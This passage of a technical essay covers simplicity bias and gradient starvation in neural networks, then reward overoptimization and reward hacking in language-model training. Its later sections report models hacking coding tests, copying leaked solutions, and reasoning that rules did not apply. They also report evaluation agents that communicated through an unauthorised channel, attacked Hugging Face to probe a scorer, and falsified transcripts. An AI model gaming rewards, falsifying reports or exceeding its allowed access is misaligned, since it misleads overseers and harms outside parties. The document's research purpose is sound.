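On a plateau, the loss is nearly flat in the useful direction, so it is uninformative rather than deceptive. Correlation between low-order and higher-order patterns plays the same role as the intermediate terms in a staircase function. Training on CIFAR-10 shows no such plateaus, which suggests that these patterns tend to occur together in real photographs. If so, learning low-order statistics first speeds up the rest of learning.

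### Word frequencies and word pairs

In text, a mean corresponds to how often each word occurs, and a covariance to how often one word follows another. Belrose and colleagues proved that these frequencies are the moments of a standard numerical encoding of text. They tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on random text with the same word or word-pair frequencies as real text. The loss on this text reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The second fall probably has a different cause, since by then the larger models could use the start of a passage to identify what kind of text it was.

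The pattern is not peculiar to one architecture. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 snapshots of transformers and of two alternative designs, Mamba and RWKV. In every case the models' predictions first came to resemble plain word frequencies, then the frequencies of pairs, then those of longer runs up to five words. At the height of the first phase, word frequency, five-word frequency and similarity in meaning to the context together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the log-probabilities the models gave to words. Later in training they still explained at least half. (The Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained only briefly.)

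Some of the early reliance persists in fully trained models, which still give common words more probability than the five-word frequencies justify. Smaller models stay closer to the low-order counts than larger ones do. Michaelov and colleagues suggest limited capacity as the reason.

Trained models also keep weights that make word-pair predictions. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained models for a small set of weights that reproduces these predictions when every other weight outside a few basic components is zero. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of the weights they searched were enough for a correlation of 0.96 with true word-pair predictions, while the full model's correlation was only 0.63. Removing these weights badly damaged the full model, which indicates that later abilities depend on the early ones. Finding such a set proves little by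 itself, because the method can find weaker versions even in untrained models.

### When an easy cue keeps a harder feature out

In all these cases, the loss was still large after the network had learned the early statistics, so the network kept learning from the remaining error. An easy cue that removes nearly all the error is more dangerous because it leaves little to learn from.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset in which each example is a list of 50 numbers, any of which is enough to determine the label. The first number separates the two classes with a single threshold. In each of the other 49, the classes occupy five alternating bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the first number, although using all 50 would have made them much harder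 to fool. Scrambling the first number reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling the other 49 had no effect on their answers.

The same thing happened with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers learned the digits and ignored the vehicles.

Shah and colleagues then weakened the easy cue until it could predict only 95% of labels, while every harder feature (now with seven bands) still predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the cue alone and got about 95% of test examples right. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and other settings did not change this. Yet the same networks reached 100% when trained on data without the cue, so they had enough capacity and enough examples to learn the bands.

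### Gradient starvation

A network trained with the usual cross-entropy loss learns little from examples it already classifies correctly with high confidence. For two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive for a correct answer and grows with the network's confidence. Every gradient from that example contains the factor 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when m = 0, about 0.007 when m = 5 and about 0.00005 when m = 10. Once the network has learned a cue that produces large margins, it therefore learns very little about other cues from those examples.

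A hypothetical model with two inputs shows how strong this effect can be. Both inputs always have the same sign as the label, but the cue has size 3 and the true feature has size 1. With weights a and b, the margin is 3a + b. If both weights start at zero and training takes very small steps, a is always three times b, so the cue supplies 90% of the margin. If the cue reverses after training, the margin becomes −3a + b, which is negative, so the model gets every example wrong.

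The cue also slows learning of the true feature. In this model, b takes about 800 times as long to reach 1 as it would without the cue. Squared error is worse, because b stops permanently at 0.1. The two inputs compete even with this loss because they always agree.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for a related case, in which a feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of an equally reliable but rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) generalized the idea, defining one feature as starving another if strengthening the first weakens the network's final response to the second. It proves that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength in very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights.

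A small experiment in the same paper shows how abrupt the switch can be. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two classes of points on a plane, using both axes. When the points were moved slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

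The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs. This limits the network's confidence, so examples that the cue already classifies continue to contribute to the gradient. One test used handwritten digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels wrong. The digits' colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. The network classified 23.7% of test images correctly after ordinary training and 68.4% after training with spectral decoupling. The penalised network still learned the colour cue, but with less confidence, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. The comparison somewhat overstates the remedy's benefit, because the experimenters used test images to choose its settings.

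| Training data | How often the cue predicts the label | Accuracy after the cue fails | Accuracy if trained without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and five-band features | 100% | chance (cue scrambled) | 100% |
| Digit joined to photograph | 100% | chance (cue scrambled) | 95.4% |
| Noisy threshold and seven-band features | 95% | chance (cue scrambled) | 100% |
| Coloured digits | 80% or 90% | 23.7% (cue mostly reversed) | 73.0% |

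These failures differ in kind. When the cue is perfect, a rule based on the cue and a rule based on the true feature both reach zero training error, so the training signal does not favour the intended one. With the coloured digits, colour matches the training labels more often than shape can, so the loss favours the wrong rule and is a misspecified proxy. The noisy threshold comes closest to a deceptive objective, because the bands would give a lower error on new data, yet training leads away from them. Even there, the networks fitted at least 98% of their training examples, presumably by memorising most of the cases the cue got wrong, so little error was left to learn from.

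Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias rely on partly artificial data, in which features are easier to define. Ordinary photographs give a milder result. *Gradient Starvation* reports a test in which a network had to tell blond from dark hair in pictures of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. The network was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% on blond men, its worst group. A variant of spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy by about three points.

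### More data

Whether more data helps depends on how often the shortcut fails. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and the corrections it needs. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while the true rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the true rule gives the shorter description after about 3,100 examples. If the shortcut is always right, it gives the shorter description no matter how many examples there are.

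Marty and colleagues found that networks on a partly artificial benchmark switched features in the order this theory predicts. More data can also do harm, by making it worthwhile to learn a complicated cue that is unreliable. The theory fits Shah and colleagues' results with perfect cues. Their result with a 95% cue is harder to explain, because the networks had enough data to learn the bands on their own and still did not. Either switching to the bands would have needed more data, or gradient descent does not find the shortest description.

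### Is the order in the data or in the network?

In *Position*, a paper that calls for more study of how training unfolds, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise a different explanation for the order of learning. Networks might simply learn whatever patterns occur disproportionately often, and patterns that low-order statistics describe well might be especially common, either in nature or because of how people collect data.

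Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that the structure of images is crucial to explaining why networks generalise. In the photographs they describe, of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, the strength of brightness variations fell roughly as the inverse square of their spatial frequency. Gradual changes across an image therefore dominate fine detail, and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Any learner would meet strong low-order signals in such data, which makes it plausible that networks learn low-order statistics first.

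Michaelov and colleagues found agreement between architectures, which also fits this explanation. They suggest that next-word prediction may be the decisive factor. But all their models learned by gradient descent, so a bias in gradient descent would produce the same agreement.

Shah and colleagues' data are evidence against frequency being the whole explanation. They proved a version of their result for two-layer networks trained on data with one threshold feature and one three-band feature, each of which determines the label in every example. The threshold feature has a different mean in each class. If the two outer bands are equally common, the three-band feature has the same mean in both classes and differs only in its spread. The two features are equally frequent and predictive, yet training puts almost all the weight on the threshold feature. With the 95% cue, the network even relies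 more on the less predictive feature. These results don't establish how much of the order in which networks learn the statistics of photographs and text comes from the same bias.

An experiment that varies order and predictive strength separately could help show why networks learn some statistics first. In one dataset of images with 100 random pixels, the first pixel would match the label in 95% of images, and the product of three other pixels would match it in 60%. A second dataset would swap the percentages. If networks learn the strongest pattern first, they should learn the product first in the second dataset, but if they are biased towards low orders, they should learn the single pixel first in both. Training on each pattern alone would show how long it takes to learn without competition. Repeating the test with a network that receives products of pixels as inputs would show whether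 changing the network can reverse which pattern is learned first on the same data.

An experimenter could extend this to photographs with the editing method that Belrose and colleagues used. The experimenter could bring the means and covariances of the ten CIFAR-10 classes gradually closer together, until those statistics predicted the class less well than the higher-order statistics did, and see which the network used first.

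## Observations from large-model training: rewards that are gamed and rewards that are wrong

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving each possible next token a probability. Developers first pretrain it to predict huge amounts of existing text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

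The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers two main sources of reward scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests on code.

A common method for the second kind, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

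Pretraining largely determines how often a group of attempts includes at least one success. For a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance is about 8% in a group of eight. For a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.08%. A network with random weights would almost never solve an algebra problem, so it would learn almost nothing from the same reward.

### Optimising a reward model too far

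Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimisation against a learned reward model continues too long. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

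They optimised against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the score from the large model rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the fitted curves for the large model's score are:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
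- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n form using results for n up to 1,000, then tested it on new data up to n = 60,000, which it also fitted.

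Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimising against them did less harm. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early and gave no better true score at a given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for instance, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall by themselves. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score.

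The failure is therefore a wrong best point, as in the content-recommender example.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A curve quadratic in d, like the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well, so the data do not establish which formula is correct.

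Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data. They found that the gain in true reward scales roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 41%.

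The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The derivation assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise between answers, so the close fit is somewhat surprising. All three studies used a model in place of human judges, so they measure the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want.

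### Tests that reward cheating

Coding tasks use tests in place of a reward model. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how these tasks are usually built. Developers take a problem that programmers have already fixed in a public project, give an agent the code from before the fix, and reward it if hidden tests pass. An agent can sometimes pass by interfering with the tests or finding a copy of the solution, and training reinforces this just as it would a real fix.

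In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined reward hacking in the company's production training environments and the wider misbehaviour that followed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar association. Scores for misaligned behaviour (behaviour contrary to the developers' intentions) clearly rose when a model began hacking its reward, with no such rise in runs that never learned to hack. The experimenters did not choose which runs would discover a hack, so the runs might have differed in other ways, but the timing suggests that the hacking contributed.

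The models' instructions also affected what they learned from hacking. In some runs, "inoculation prompts" presented hacking as acceptable in that setting. These models still hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never hacked. The experimenters then tried to instil the same belief in advance by training a model on artificial documents. The model expressed the belief even under adversarial questioning, but the training did not protect it from the wider misalignment.

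Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether training a model to follow rules would stop it from learning to cheat. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, on constitutions that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacking. To measure hacking, they used separate tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass.

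Without the constitution, the hacking rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on a constitution also learned to hack, and continuing to reward them for following it did not reduce the hacking. They still hacked less than the original model on short written tasks, which were unlike the coding environments. Monitoring systems caught a smaller share of their coding hacks.

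In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. In 60 steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82%. The constitution-trained models had reached 60% by then, and nearly caught up by step 120. In 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers, the preceding reasoning included a claim that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. The researchers deliberately designed this reward to favour the wrong behaviour, so the result shows how readily new training overrides earlier training, but not how often developers make such a mistake.

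Instructing a model not to cheat may not help. In coding experiments reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that had learned to hack did so in 49.8% of answers under the prompt used in training, and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited it. The paper's training method, which adds a regularisation term, suppressed the hacking.

An honest solution and a successful cheat both pass the tests, so they earn the same reward on a single task. Across many tasks, their average rewards usually differ. If a model can solve 40% of its tasks honestly but a cheat works on 90%, cheating earns more on average, and the highest-reward policy within the model's reach is not the intended one.

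Training finds the cheat sooner when the pretrained model produces it more often. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of cheating by e^(0.1 × 0.5), or about 1.05. If updates use exact averages over all possible answers, a cheat that starts at one answer in 100 grows to half of all answers after about 92 updates, and one that starts at one in a million takes about 276. But if each update samples only 1,000 answers, the rarer cheat first appears after about 1,000 updates on average. A fault in the reward that goes unnoticed with one model can therefore lead another to cheat in most of its answers.

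*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that some models learned to cheat in its test environment and others did not. When cheating began, the true reward stopped rising for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and fell for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A developer who saw only the proxy reward would have missed the change.

When the behavior that maximizes a reward is not the intended one, better search does not fix the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted for language models a set of simple grid environments originally built to study safety in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did not remove the agents' proxy-reward failures in these environments, and the paper suggests that standard improvements to exploration may not either.

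Developers have seen such behaviour outside controlled experiments. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied reference solutions left in their coding environments, both in training and in evaluation. The developers removed the copies and protected the test files. The training cases matter more here, because rewarding a copied solution could make later copying more likely. The examples show that copied solutions could earn rewards, but measuring how this affected what the models learned would require comparing models trained with and without the leaked solutions.

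### Random and incorrect rewards

The coding results suggest that a model learns whatever its reward favours. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model can improve even when its reward favours no particular behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. It solved 49.4% of them before training.

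| Reward | Which answers earn it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | those that match the known solution | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | those that match the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | those that match a wrong answer the original model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | half of all answers, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | those that put something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

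The random reward is independent of the answer, so it gives no guidance. The incorrect reward has the wrong optimum, since a model that maximised it would get every training question wrong. Yet training with either reward produced most of the gain that correct rewards produced.

The effect depended strongly on the test and the model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Both OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards.

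Shao and colleagues' main explanation is that training amplified a habit the Qwen model had from pretraining. Before this training, 65% of its answers included Python code, although it could not run it. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Under random rewards, the share with code eventually reached 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 percentage points, roughly half of the gain.

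Direct tests partly support the explanation. Making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 15 points without any training, but lowered that of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When answers containing Python could no longer earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping the Qwen model. The incorrect reward still worked as well as before on MATH-500, so other habits must also have contributed.

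Clipping may explain why random rewards would amplify any habit. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a coin-flip reward lowers the probability of a good answer as often as it raises it. But GRPO also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has grown by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can gain ten percentage points before clipping applies, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours what the model already tends to write.

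Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably raise accuracy or the use of code over 650 steps, and individual runs improved or declined by chance. This resembles genetic drift in UMDA, where finite samples moved probabilities that the score did not affect. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in 2025, but gave clipping a central role in their February 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derived a limit on the size of the clipping bias and concluded that the bias gives no meaningful learning signal. Clipping made the models' outputs less varied, but lower variety alone did not improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which a habit peculiar to Qwen could not explain. They cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently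 help and sometimes did harm.

**Contaminated tests.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems that leaked into pretraining data. Training might then make the model recite solutions it has already seen, which would explain the much smaller gains on the newer competition. But Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. Recalling final answers would not explain this, but remembering a method might.

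*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked inside the model for parts that activate memorised answers. The paper treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Switching to a better method would produce the same change, so this criterion assumes much of what must be proved to support the contamination theory.

Weak baselines may also exaggerate the gains. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could substantially raise the Qwen model's score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that trained models should at least beat the original model when it is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Part of the reported improvement may come from learning to respond properly to the test's format.

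These explanations can all be partly right, and their importance may vary between models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two of the kinds of task tested, which suggests that the match between model and task matters. A rising test score therefore does not show that the reward favoured the intended behaviour.

### New solutions or more frequent old ones

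If random rewards can bring out existing abilities, correct rewards might mostly do the same. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that they do. It compared trained models with their base models and found that the base models could already produce the solutions the trained models wrote. Training made correct answers more frequent but often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve at all. Six popular training methods gave similar results. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers could introduce new ways of reasoning.

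An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve and narrow at once.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average success, one attempt | Average success, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99% |
| Trained model | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model is better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model is better for someone who can generate 200 answers and check them all.

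Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, found another reason to doubt that higher scores mean new abilities. They used two problems with unique, checkable solutions: scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence, whose numbers need not be adjacent in the original sequence. Training improved scores, but often by reinforcing superficial rules of thumb instead of new strategies.

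*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite in its title. A curriculum gives a model easier problems before harder ones, which could help it learn problems it almost never solves at first. Suppose a hard problem needs two independent steps, and the base model gets each right 1% of the time. It then solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems first raises each step to 50%, the model solves the hard problem 25% of the time, and ordinary training can improve it from there. The easier problems play the same role as the low-order terms in a staircase function.

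Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. In 200 attempts, the base model would find the solution about 2% of the time, so the trained model would seem to have learned something new, but in 100,000 attempts the base model would almost certainly find it too. A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, so "already in the base model" means little without a limit on attempts. Part of the dispute is about where to set that limit.

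For problems far beyond that limit, the reward gives no guidance because the model never samples a success. The cause of narrowing is less clear. In the example, 85% of groups of eight answers to problem B contain no correct one, so the rare solution could disappear through drift. Updates that help with problem A could also suppress it, since both problems use the same weights. In that case the reward would be a deceptive objective. Comparing coverage before and after training cannot distinguish these causes. An experiment could train on problem B alone with much larger groups, which would reduce the drift and remove the effect of A's updates.

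### Agents that targeted their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation METR, examines the agents' conduct. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

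The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway, which led to the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary.

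The agents spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that, as far as METR knows, did not exist. They assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in an unintended way, so they researched ways to falsify the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Some agents joined the attack after reasoning that it was outside the scope of their task.

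When a task was impossible, agents could pass only by an unintended route, so the evaluation gave its highest score to behavior its designers did not intend. This does not establish what went wrong in training, because METR's investigation covered an evaluation and excluded earlier incidents during training. Rewards for cheating on broken tasks could have taught the agents to target scorers. The agents might also have learned persistence from sound rewards and applied it where it did harm, or picked up the idea of targeting scorers from pretraining text.

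Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards which conflict with a model's rules could be one factor in this incident and in another, reported by Anthropic, in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets while reasoning that they were simulated. Their experiments make the idea plausible, since a model trained in hackable environments went on to cheat on impossible tasks, but they used a much smaller model and their own training process. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether specific reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the behaviour.

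The available accounts also depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report and allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR says no important information was missing except where the report notes it, but acknowledges that concern about discouraging future cooperation influenced some of its editorial decisions. METR also used AI agents for much of the analysis, and says they are often unreliable.

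Outside researchers can rarely repeat such work because they lack the models, the training environments and the records. The most informative test would be to train the same model twice, once with the broken or hackable tasks and once without, and give both versions the same impossible evaluation. Only OpenAI could run this test on the models involved in the July incident.
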